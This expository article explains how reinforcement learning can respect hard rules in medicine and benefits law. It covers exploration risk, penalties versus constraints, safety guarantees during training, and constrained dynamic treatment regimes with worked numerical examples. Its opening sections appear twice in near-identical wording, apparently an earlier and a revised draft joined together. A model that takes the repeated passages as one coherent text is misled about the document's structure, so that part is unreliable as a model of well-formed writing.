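# Reinforcement learning in medicine and law: keeping the rules while the system learns

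## What reinforcement learning does while it learns, and why rules matter then

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. After each action the system receives a number, called the reward, and over many decisions it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It is not given a list of correct answers. Engineers have used the method to play Go and to control cooling in data centres. In medicine, researchers have used it to propose fluid and drug doses for patients in intensive care, to control anaesthesia and to decide when to send phone reminders.

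Medicine and law pose a difficulty that Go does not, because their rules forbid some actions from the first decision onwards. A doctor may not give penicillin to a patient with a known severe allergy to see what happens, and an official may not withhold a hearing in order to collect data. A system that learns by trial and error will try these actions too unless somebody prevents it.

### Two cases and a formula

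Researchers in this field most often use sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as their test case. For a patient in intensive care with sepsis, the state is what the record shows at a given moment: blood pressure, laboratory values, drugs so far, and allergies. The action is a treatment choice, such as a dose of fluid or of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward might be 100 points if the patient survives and nothing otherwise, so it arrives long after most of the choices that led to it. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action from the information it has about the situation. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that the record is an imperfect picture of the patient's state and that an "action" in it may be an order nobody carried out.

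Suppose a benefits office has a queue of open claims. The state is the content of a file and the time the claimant has waited. The office can pay, ask for a document, pass the file to an officer or suspend payment. It might earn a point for each claim it closes at the right amount, with a deduction for every week of delay. Suppose the statute forbids suspension until the claimant has had written notice and a chance to reply. That requirement, as people state it, is a rule. It becomes a constraint when it is put into a form that a machine can check, here a notice date in the file and at least fourteen days between that date and the suspension. An action or sequence of events that breaks the constraint is a violation. Time an officer spends on one claim can also delay others. Zhao makes the same point about hospital appointments and outreach calls, where helping one person can delay another,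 so the value of a policy has to include the waiting it causes.

Both cases fit the standard model, the Markov decision process. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define it by five parts:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the discounted reward it collects on average:

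V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Learning means searching for the policy with the highest value. Medical statisticians have their own version of a policy, the dynamic treatment regime, which sets treatment at each stage of care based on the patient's history so far. "Markov" refers to the assumption in P that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that matters. If the benefits file has no field for the date of notice, training cannot produce a system that reliably follows the notice rule. None of the five parts marks an action as forbidden, so the system will evaluate a forbidden action like any other unless a designer removes it from A.

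### The arithmetic of exploration

Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state. After taking an action, the system updates only that estimate, moving it towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Yu and colleagues give the conditions under which the estimates settle on the correct values, and one of them is that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often. Taken literally, this requires giving the contraindicated drug to every kind of patient, again and again. No system runs for ever, but the condition still favours trying every action, including those the rules forbid.

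Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their effects. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. If ε is 10% and two of ten treatments are contraindicated for the patient, the chance that random choice leads to a forbidden treatment is 0.10 × 2/10, or 2%, per decision. Over 5,000 such decisions, the expected number of forbidden treatments is 100.

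That figure assumes that the system's preferred choice is always allowed. Early in training, when its estimates are poor, that choice may be forbidden, so the expected number of forbidden treatments is at least 100. The chance of getting through all 5,000 decisions without one is 0.98 to the power of 5,000, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴. By the 35th decision, the system is more likely than not to have chosen at least one.

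Lowering ε reduces the number of forbidden treatments, but the system also learns less. To bring the expected number of forbidden treatments below one, ε must fall below 0.1%. The system then makes about five random choices in 5,000 decisions, an average of half a trial per treatment, and learns almost nothing from them. More refined methods select their trials instead of choosing at random, but some of these are also unsafe. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes systems that explore by favouring states they have rarely visited, even when those states are unsafe.

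If the system draws only from the eight permitted treatments, the expected number of violations drops to zero with no loss of useful learning. A shield, which blocks or replaces actions that could break a constraint, extends this approach to actions that could lead to a violation several steps later. Both methods require someone to know beforehand which two treatments are forbidden for each patient.

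### Who bears the mistakes

A system can learn from old records, from a simulator or from live decisions, and the practical difference is who is harmed by its mistakes.

Offline learning means learning a policy from records of past decisions, without trying new actions on anyone. Zhao reports that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. Any mistakes doctors made in the recorded cases have already affected those patients, and training adds no new ones. The first patients treated under the finished policy still face a risk, because it may recommend treatments that doctors seldom chose, and the records contain the least evidence about those treatments.

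Mistakes made in a simulator harm no one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simulated trial, and its ethics declaration states that the research needed no ethical approval. Simulation also allows failure on a scale that would be impossible in a clinic. Each training run in *CRAX*, a set of test tasks for simulated robots, lasted 500 million steps (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). But a simulator contains only what its makers put in. Zhao notes that simulators of hospital operations may leave out how the organisation responds to a new policy, and the omission then harms real people.

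In online learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions as it takes them, so its mistakes affect the people it is dealing with at the time. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this with real patients, using Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Between September 2023 and July 2024, the trial enrolled 79 participants for 70 days each. Twice a day, the system decided whether to send a prompt. The state included the past week's brushing and recent use of the app. The reward was based on brushing quality, adjusted for a prompt's effect on later behaviour. Every Sunday, the system updated its policy using all participants' data so far.

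Oralytics could explore freely because neither of its two actions was forbidden. At worst, a bad choice would annoy someone or waste a chance to help. If the software failed to build a proper schedule, the fallback was to send each prompt with probability one half. Choosing at random would be unacceptable in a system that selects among ten drugs, two of them dangerous to the patient. The trial is good evidence that online learning can run under an ethics board's approval and a registered protocol, but it has little bearing on treatments where some options are off limits.

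### A penalty is not a prohibition

Many designers first try subtracting points whenever the system does something forbidden, so that it learns to avoid the penalty. Suppose survival is worth 100 points and giving a contraindicated drug loses 10 points. The system estimates a 60% chance of survival with the best permitted drug and 75% with the contraindicated one. The permitted drug scores 60 and the contraindicated drug scores 75 − 10 = 65, so the system gives the contraindicated drug. Raising the penalty to 20 reverses this choice, but the system will still break the rule for a patient whose estimated gain is 25 points, even if that gain is entirely an estimation error.

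Even an enormous penalty doesn't prevent violations during ε-greedy exploration. The random draws ignore the system's estimates, so a penalty of a million points still leaves the count at 100 forbidden treatments, and the system typically finds out about the penalty by incurring it. Once learning is finished, a policy with accurate estimates will avoid the drug if using it is a simple, certain violation and the penalty exceeds all the reward the system could collect. But if an action breaks a rule only occasionally, the expected penalty is much smaller. A 1,000-point penalty with a one in 10,000 chance of being applied has an expected value of a tenth of a point, which a slight benefit outweighs.

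Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for explicit constraints in deep learning, use a toy example to show a further problem. A dial x runs from 0 to π/2. The designer wants cos x as small as possible, but sin x must not exceed a limit somewhere between 0 and 1. The right answer is to turn the dial up until sin x just meets the limit. If a fixed penalty of c × sin x replaces the limit, the dial never stops there. When c is below 1, the dial goes to the top and breaks the limit, and when c is above 1, it drops to zero and all the benefit is lost. The right penalty does exist when the problem is convex, but deep learning problems rarely are.

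Tomilin and colleagues tested training methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method with a fixed penalty, which subtracted cost from reward, ended within the set limit in 88% of tasks at the easiest level and 25% at the hardest, or 50% overall. A method that kept adjusting the weight of the penalty during training ended within the limit in 96%, but earned considerably less reward. The figures do not carry over to clinics, because the tasks involved robots and the limit applied only to average cost, but they suggest that a fixed penalty is least reliable when the task is hard.

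Ramirez and colleagues also raise a point about accountability that seems to me the most important one for law.

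## What reinforcement learning does while it learns, and why rules matter then

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. After each action the system receives a number, called the reward, instead of being told the correct answer, and over many decisions it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used the method to play Go and to manage cooling in data centres. In medicine, researchers have used it to propose fluid and drug doses for patients in intensive care, to control anaesthesia and to choose when to send phone reminders.

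Medicine and law pose a problem that Go does not, because their rules forbid some actions from the first decision, while the system is still learning. A doctor may not give penicillin to a patient with a known severe allergy to see what happens, and an official may not withhold a hearing to collect data. A system that learns by trial and error will try such actions unless somebody prevents it.

### Two cases and a formula

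Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a recurring test case in this field. For a patient in intensive care with sepsis, the state is what the record shows at a given moment: blood pressure, laboratory values, drugs so far and allergies. The action is a treatment choice, such as a dose of fluid or of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward might be 100 points if the patient survives and nothing otherwise, so it arrives long after most of the choices that led to it. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in a given state. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that even these basic parts are hard to establish, because the record is an imperfect picture of the patient and an "action" in it may be an order that nobody carried out.

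Suppose a benefits office has a queue of open claims, and the statute forbids it to suspend payment until the claimant has had written notice and a chance to reply. The state is the content of a file and the time the claimant has waited. The office can pay, ask for a document, pass the file to an officer or suspend payment. The reward might be a point for each claim closed at the right amount, minus a penalty for each week of delay. The notice requirement, stated in words, is a rule. It becomes a constraint when it is put into a form that a machine can check, in this case a notice date in the file and at least fourteen days between that date and the suspension. An action or sequence of events that breaks the constraint is a violation. Claims also compete for the officer's time. Zhao makes the same point about hospital appointments and outreach calls, where helping one person can delay another,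 so the value of a policy has to include the waiting it causes.

Both cases fit the standard model, the Markov decision process. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define it by five parts:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the discounted reward it collects on average:

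V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Learning means searching for the policy with the highest value. (Medical statisticians use a closely related idea, the dynamic treatment regime, which sets treatment at each stage of care from the patient's history so far.) "Markov" refers to the assumption in P that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that matters. If the benefits file has no field for the date of notice, training cannot produce a system that reliably follows the notice rule. None of the five parts marks an action as forbidden, so the system evaluates a forbidden action like any other unless a designer removes it from A.

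### The arithmetic of exploration

Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state. After taking an action, the system moves the estimate for that state and action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Estimates for untried actions don't change. Yu and colleagues give the conditions under which the estimates settle on the correct values, and one condition is that the system visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. Taken literally, this means giving every drug to every kind of patient again and again, including patients for whom it is contraindicated. No system runs forever, but learning this way still favours trying actions that the rules forbid.

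Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn their effects. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value. If ε is 10% and two of ten treatments are contraindicated for each patient, exploration has a 0.10 × 2/10, or 2%, chance of selecting a forbidden treatment at each decision. Over 5,000 decisions, the expected number of forbidden treatments is 100.

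That figure assumes that the system's preferred choice is always allowed. Early in training, when the estimates are poor, the system may prefer a forbidden treatment, so the true figure could be higher than 100. The chance of getting through all 5,000 decisions without a forbidden treatment is 0.98 to the power of 5,000, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴. A violation is more likely than not by the 35th decision.

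Lowering ε makes forbidden treatments rarer, but it also limits what the system can learn. To bring the expected number of forbidden treatments below one, ε must fall below 0.1%. The system then makes at most about five random choices in 5,000 decisions, an average of half a trial per treatment, and learns almost nothing from them. More refined methods direct their trials instead of choosing at random, but Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, describe some that favour rarely visited states even when those states are unsafe.

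The obvious remedy is to draw only from the eight permitted treatments, which brings the expected number to zero. A shield extends this remedy by also blocking or replacing actions that could break a constraint several steps later. Both methods require someone to know beforehand which two treatments to rule out for each patient.

### Who bears the mistakes

A system can learn from old records, a simulator or live decisions, and the practical difference is who is harmed by its mistakes.

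Offline learning means learning a policy from records of past decisions, without trying new actions on anyone. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline, according to Zhao, because unsafe exploration is unacceptable. Any mistakes the doctors made have already affected the patients in the records, and training adds none. The first patients treated under the finished policy still face a risk, because it may recommend treatments that doctors seldom chose, and the records contain the least evidence about those.

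A system that learns in a simulator can make mistakes without harming anyone. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simulated trial, and its ethics declaration states that the research needed no ethical approval. Simulation also allows far more failures than any clinic could accept. In *CRAX*, a set of test tasks for simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) gave each training run 500 million steps. But a simulator contains only what its makers put in. Zhao notes that simulators of hospital operations may leave out how the organisation responds to a new policy, and real people then suffer the consequences.

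In online learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions as it takes them, so its mistakes affect the people it is serving at the time. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind of learning with real patients. The trial used Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, and enrolled 79 participants for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day the system decided whether to send a prompt, based on a state that included the past week's brushing and recent use of the app. The reward was based on brushing quality, adjusted for the effect of a prompt on later behaviour. Every Sunday the system updated its policy using all participants' data so far.

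Oralytics could explore because no rule forbade either of its two actions. A bad choice might annoy someone or waste a chance to help. If the software failed to build a proper schedule, it was designed to send each prompt with probability one half. That fallback would be unacceptable in a system choosing among ten drugs, two of them dangerous to the patient. The trial is good evidence that online learning can run under an ethics board's approval and a registered protocol, but it has little bearing on treatments where some options are forbidden.

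### A penalty is not a prohibition

Many designers begin by subtracting points whenever the system does something forbidden, so that it learns to avoid the penalty. Suppose survival is worth 100 points and the penalty for giving a contraindicated drug is 10. If the system estimates a 60% chance of survival with the best permitted drug and 75% with the contraindicated one, it gives the contraindicated drug, because 75 − 10 = 65 is more than 60. A penalty of 20 would reverse that choice, but the system would still give the contraindicated drug to a patient for whom the estimated gain was 25 points, even if that estimate was wrong.

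Even an enormous penalty doesn't prevent violations while the system learns. The random draws in ε-greedy exploration don't depend on the estimates, so a penalty of a million points still leaves 100 forbidden treatments, and the system learns about the penalty by incurring it. Once learning is finished, a policy with accurate estimates will avoid the drug if the violation is simple and certain and the penalty exceeds all the reward the system could ever collect. But if an action breaks a rule only occasionally, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion. A 1,000-point penalty with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being incurred averages a tenth of a point, which a slight benefit outweighs. Zhao therefore advises against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards.

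A fixed penalty can also fail to give the right answer, whatever its size. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper arguing for explicit constraints in deep learning, gives a toy example. The designer chooses x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible, while sin x must not exceed a limit somewhere between 0 and 1. The best choice is the x at which sin x equals the limit. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of c × sin x, no value of c leads to that choice. When c is below 1, x rises to π/2 and breaks the limit. When c is above 1, x falls to 0, where cos x is largest. A suitable penalty does exist when the problem is convex, but deep learning problems rarely are.

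Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method that used a fixed penalty, subtracting cost from reward, ended within the cost limit in 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 25% at the hardest, and 50% overall. A method that kept adjusting the weight of the penalty during training ended within the limit in 96%, but failed to reach high rewards. Because these were robots under an average limit, the figures do not carry over to clinics, but they suggest that a fixed penalty keeps within the limit least often on hard tasks.

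Explicit limits also help auditors hold people accountable for changes to the rules. If the benefits office states that unlawful suspensions must be zero, anyone can see a later change to "at most five". If it only sets a penalty, Ramirez and colleagues observe, somebody can lower the number and the change will look like ordinary tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, such as shorter waiting times. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*.

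### Three promises

A designer who wants more than encouragement must decide what to promise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven mathematical forms of safety requirement. For present purposes they reduce to these:

- No violation ever: P(violation at step t) = 0, for every t.
- No violation, with a stated probability: P(any violation during the course) ≤ δ.
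- Violations below a limit on average: E[number of violations during the course] ≤ d.

A hard constraint must hold at every decision, however much reward is lost. An average limit caps expected violations or harm over many decisions, so it allows individual violations. For example, a limit of d = 0.02 violations per patient allows twenty violations among 1,000 patients. The limit is met whether twenty patients suffer one violation each or one patient suffers all twenty.

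An example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far an individual run can end up from the average. At each step, a system can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy always goes left five times and then stops. If only the average damage is limited to 5, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at each step. One run in six then ends with no damage, about one in six ends with 10 or more, and about one in 38 with 20 or more.

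A limit on the average number of violations also limits the probability of having any. Each course with a violation contains at least one, so the probability can never exceed the expected number, and an average limit of 0.01 per patient guarantees a probability of at most 1%. The reverse doesn't hold, because a 1% chance of violation doesn't limit how many violations occur when there are any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable average limit can imply the probability promise without being equivalent to it. However, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds under which working with the probability directly gives a better balance of reward and safety than using an average limit.

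A stated probability also needs a stated period. A 0.1% chance per decision would compound to about 13% over the 140 decisions of one Oralytics participant. A promise that something will "never" happen must specify what it covers. A designer can promise that the system will never order a drug on the patient's recorded allergy list, but not that it will never order a drug to which the patient is allergic, because the list may be incomplete. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a similar limit for drones, where an absolute guarantee against collision may be unrealistic if other aircraft may behave erratically.

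### During learning and after it

Any of these promises may cover only the finished policy or every step on the way to it, and titles and abstracts do not always make clear which. Hasanbeig and colleagues found in 2020 that most methods for safe reinforcement learning reduced the risk of violations by the trained system but did not ensure safety during training. The same is often true of more recent work. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove that an idealised version of *SB-TRPO*, a method for hard constraints, converges to zero cost, but this describes the end of learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, yet its proof allows unsafe policies throughout an initial estimation phase and guarantees only that every policy after that phase is safe with high probability.

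The gap also appears in experiments. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on a task where a simulated humanoid must stay below a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, one of them by more than the limit itself on average. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of simulated tutoring systems, tested a filter that removed forbidden actions only at evaluation. The filter did not change training, where violations occurred in nearly every episode.

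None of this need be a problem in a simulator, but it is decisive with live patients. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as one reason why safety is more than another reward term. Many methods also assume that the system can return to any state from any other, and Wachi and colleagues point out that this fails after a catastrophic action. Unlike a game, treatment can't be restarted after a patient dies, and a family that lost its flat while the benefits office had suspended its money won't get the flat back when the office repays them.

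### What medicine and law share, and where they part

Medicine and law both write down many of their rules, in drug labels and treatment protocols or in statutes and regulations, so a designer can start from those rules before the system makes its first decision. Both fields also impose duties to individuals, such as a doctor's duty of care to each patient and an office's duty to notify each claimant. A limit that holds only on average fits these duties poorly, because meeting a duty to 999 people does not excuse failing to meet it for one more. Zhao argues that in clinical settings, limits on expected cost may not suffice when a violation is rare but grave.

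Medicine and law differ in what counts as success. Medicine can usually measure an outcome, such as whether the patient lived or how their blood pressure changed. These measures are imperfect. Zhao notes that deaths are too rare for a system to learn from quickly, and that rewarding short hospital stays can reward sending people home too early. Still, two doctors who disagree about a treatment can often agree on what evidence would settle the question.

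It is harder to measure whether a suspension of benefits was lawful. Suppose the office sends its notice in a language the claimant cannot read. A constraint that checks only the date on the letter will pass it, but an official and a judge may disagree about whether it counts as notice. Marra and colleagues stress that a formal guarantee covers the real requirement only if the formal specification captures it faithfully, and here people dispute what the requirement is. Medicine has some of this problem too, since many contraindications leave room for judgement. In law, the ruling may come years later, on appeal, after the system has decided thousands of claims on the interpretation the court rejects.

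## Writing a course of treatment and its limits as a decision problem

A doctor treating a long illness usually prescribes a drug, sees how the patient responds, and then continues, adds a second drug or changes course. A dynamic treatment regime sets out the decision rules in advance, one for each stage of care. It can also include limits on harm, and small differences in how a designer words those limits can change which drug the patient gets first.

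### The regime

Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, defined a regime as a list of rules for adjusting treatment as a patient's condition changes, and set out to estimate, from experiments or ordinary records, which list gives the best average response. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) names Murphy and Robins (2004) as the pioneers of the subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, use Chakraborty and Murphy's (2014) description, in which the rules depend on the patient's evolving health and responses to earlier treatment.

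Let X_t be the measurements that become available at stage t, and A_t the treatment the patient then receives. The history H_t is everything known just before the decision:

H_t = (X₁, A₁, X₂, A₂, …, X_t)

d = (d₁, d₂, …, d_T), with A_t = d_t(H_t)

If Y_t is the benefit from stage t, the optimal regime is the d that maximises E[Y₁ + … + Y_T]. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) describes it as the regime that would give the best average outcome if everyone in the population followed it.

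Each rule can use the whole history, so, unlike in a Markov decision process, nobody has to assume that the present state contains everything that matters. The number of stages is also fixed and usually small. But the history grows at every stage, while the studies that supply the data usually have only a few hundred patients, as Liu and colleagues point out.

A treatment rule may use only what the doctor knows at the time of the decision. The review *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* applies Murphy's framework to decisions about continuing, interrupting or switching immunotherapy, and requires the analyst to redefine at each decision point which patients are eligible for which treatments. An analyst looking at completed records could easily write a rule such as "stop the drug in patients whose response will last" by accident, but no doctor could follow it, because the doctor can't know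 in advance whose response will last.

### Working backwards

To find the best regime, an analyst starts at the last stage, where no later decision complicates the choice, and works back to the first. This is backward induction:

Q_T(h, a) = E[Y_T | H_T = h, A_T = a]

Q_t(h, a) = E[Y_t + max_b Q_{t+1}(H_{t+1}, b) | H_t = h, A_t = a]

At each stage the rule picks the treatment with the highest Q. Statisticians also call this Q-learning, but the analyst fits a model for each stage to existing records, unlike in the online version described earlier.

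Suppose drug A helps 40% of patients at once, and 90% of those recover. Drug B helps 60% at once, and 70% of those recover. If the first drug doesn't help, the doctor can add another drug or switch to a different one. When the doctor adds a drug, 60% of these patients recover and 20% suffer toxicity. When the doctor switches drugs, 20% recover and 5% suffer toxicity.

At the second stage, adding beats switching by 60% to 20%. With that choice settled, the overall recovery rates are:

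A: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.72

B: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.66

The best regime starts with A, although B produces more recoveries at the first stage (42% of all patients, compared with 36% for A). A system that maximized only first-stage recoveries would choose B.

Now suppose toxicity must not exceed 10% among patients treated at the second stage, and all patients with the same history must get the same treatment. Adding a drug breaks the limit, so the doctor has to switch:

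A: 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

B: 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.50

The limit applies only to the second stage, but it changes the first prescription because more patients reach the second stage after A, and the limit removes the better option there. If a designer trained the system without the limit and blocked the added drug afterwards, the system would still start everyone on A, and 48% of patients would recover instead of 50%.

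The best choice of treatment also depends on how the limit is worded. If the 10% refers to all patients who start treatment, B followed by the added drug is allowed, because only 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%, of them suffer toxicity, and recovery is 66%. If the limit covers only second-stage patients but the doctor may assign their treatment at random, she can give the added drug to one in three of them. Toxicity then averages 10%, and A again has a higher recovery rate than B, 56.0% to 55.3%. A clinician who asks for "no more than 10% toxicity" has probably not considered these differences, so the designer has to ask which version is meant.

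With realistic histories, the analyst needs a statistical model to estimate Q. In 2017 researchers applied deep reinforcement learning to a registry of transplant patients. *Learning the Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Medical Registry Data through Deep Q-network* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019, a different team from that of the 2022 paper) describes the approach in two steps. First, a network learns to predict what the experts would do, and then a second step estimates the long-term value of treatment. A registry contains the treatments doctors chose, so the estimates are trustworthy only if it also records the factors that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

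### What the data must supply

Choosing between A and B requires knowing how the same kind of patient would fare under each. These results are called potential outcomes, and nobody observes more than one of them for any patient. Liu and colleagues list three standard assumptions that let an analyst estimate potential outcomes from data.

- One patient's outcome doesn't depend on another patient's treatment. This fails when patients compete for beds or staff, as in the hospital queues that Zhao describes.
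- Given the recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would have done under each option. If doctors add the second drug only for patients who look strong, and nobody records how they look, the drug will appear better than it is.
- Every option has some chance of being chosen for every history. Without this, the data contain no comparison.

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial satisfies the second and third assumptions by design, because researchers randomise patients at the start and again at later decision points. In the DURABLE trial for type 2 diabetes, researchers first randomised patients to once-daily insulin glargine or a twice-daily insulin mix. After 24 weeks, patients whose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was below 7% kept their first treatment, and researchers randomised the rest again. Re-randomised patients from the glargine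 group received either the twice-daily mix or basal-bolus therapy, which combines long-acting and mealtime insulin. Those from the mix group received either basal-bolus therapy or a different mix three times a day.

The groups shrink quickly in such a trial. If 400 patients entered one, half starting on drug A and half on drug B, 120 would reach the second stage after A and 80 after B. Half of each group would get the added drug, so only 40 people would receive it after B. If 8 of them had toxicity, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%, which doesn't settle whether it exceeds 10%.

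Contraindications conflict with the third assumption, since no trial should randomise patients with a penicillin allergy to penicillin. The designer has to remove the forbidden treatment from those patients' options before estimating anything. The framework of Liu and colleagues allows this because the available treatments can depend on the patient's history, and some stages may have only one.

### Kinds of medical limit

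Most of the figures below come from *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024), a study of sepsis and mechanical ventilation. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.

| Limit | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication | No penicillin for a patient with a recorded severe allergy | Allergies, diagnoses and current drugs |
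| Dose cap | Vasopressor at no more than 1 µg per kg per minute | Proposed dose and body weight |
| Limit on sudden change | Vasopressor dose changes by no more than 0.75 µg per kg per minute between decisions | Proposed dose and previous dose |
| Safe physiological range | Mean blood pressure of 70 to 100 mmHg | A prediction of how the patient will respond |
| Cumulative toxicity | A lifetime cap on the dose of a drug | A running total, including treatment elsewhere |

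A computer can check the first three limits before anyone acts, so they can serve as hard constraints as long as the record is right. The system has only partial control over whether a patient stays within a physiological range. Patients with septic shock may arrive with blood pressure far below the range, and no policy can guarantee that they will stay inside it. A designer can restrict treatments that are likely to make matters worse, but how well this works depends on how accurately those effects are predicted.

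Lists of normal values also make poor constraints. Fang and colleagues give 70 to 100 mmHg as the safe range for mean blood pressure, but also report that clinicians typically aim for a target such as 65. Their safe range for the oxygen fraction in inhaled air is 0.5 to 0.6, which would make room air, at 0.21, unsafe. They used these ranges to examine their results, where a faulty range does little damage. As constraints, they could push a system to give oxygen to patients who don't need it.

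### A limit at every stage

Liu and colleagues developed a method for setting a separate harm limit at each stage:

maximise E_d[Y₁ + … + Y_T] subject to E_d[R₁] ≤ τ₁, …, E_d[R_T] ≤ τ_T

R_t is the harm at stage t, such as episodes of low blood sugar, and τ_t is the highest average harm the designer will accept. To estimate the harm a rule would cause, the method keeps the trial patients whose actual treatment matches the rule and weights each by the inverse of the probability of that assignment. When that probability is one half, each matching patient counts twice. The method starts at the last stage, searches for the rule with the highest benefit that stays within the limit, then moves back a stage. An exact search is computationally intractable, so Liu and colleagues use smooth approximations. The approximation for harm is conservative because it also counts part of the harm from patients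 who fall just outside the rule.

Working backwards with limits also assumes that the harm at each stage depends on the treatment given at that stage and not on earlier treatments. The two-stage example satisfies this assumption because the added drug is equally toxic after A and after B. Suppose instead that the added drug harms 14% of patients who began on A and 4% of those who began on B. In a trial that starts half the patients on each drug, 60% of those who reach the second stage began on A. Average toxicity is 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4%, or 10%, so the added drug meets the limit. But the resulting recommendation is to start everyone on A, and the added drug would then harm 14% of second-stage patients.

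When the assumption holds, the analyst can combine the 40 patients who took the added drug after B with the 60 who took it after A. If 20 of these 100 suffer toxicity, the plausible range for the toxicity rate narrows to about 12% to 28%, and the analyst can conclude that the rate exceeds a 10% limit.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, average harm at each stage will be no more than τ_t plus an error that shrinks as the trial grows. In favourable conditions that error falls with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. The shortfall in benefit falls more slowly, with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so a hospital with data on 500 patients can't use it to work out how far over the limit average harm might be.

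In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 400 patients and a harm limit of 1.4 at both stages, median harm across 600 repetitions was 1.40 at the first stage and 1.41 at the second. Harm exceeded the limit in roughly half of the repetitions, though usually by little. A method that ignored the limits produced harm of 2.68 and 2.15. A designer who wants to keep harm reliably below 1.4 should set a lower limit.

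Liu and colleagues also applied the method to 1,360 DURABLE patients. With no limits, the estimated regime started everyone on the twice-daily mix and moved those who needed more to the mix three times a day. Limiting low blood sugar at the second stage changed the later recommendation to basal-bolus therapy for everyone. When they limited only the first stage, to 1.005 episodes per four weeks, the regime started 50.7% of patients on the twice-daily mix. Estimated first-stage harm fell from 1.04 to 0.92, and the total reduction in HbA1c fell from 1.71 to 1.62 percentage points. Liu and colleagues took logarithms of the episode counts because some were extremely large, which gives less weight to the patients who had the most episodes.

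### Limits on a lifetime total

A lifetime cap doesn't fit this method, because harm depends on everything the patient has received. The simplest fix is to keep a running total in the history and refuse any dose that would push the total over the cap. That works for a dose the hospital controls, although a regime chosen without planning ahead may use up a patient's allowance before she needs it most. If the cap applies to damage instead, such as loss of heart function, nobody knows beforehand how much damage the next dose will add.

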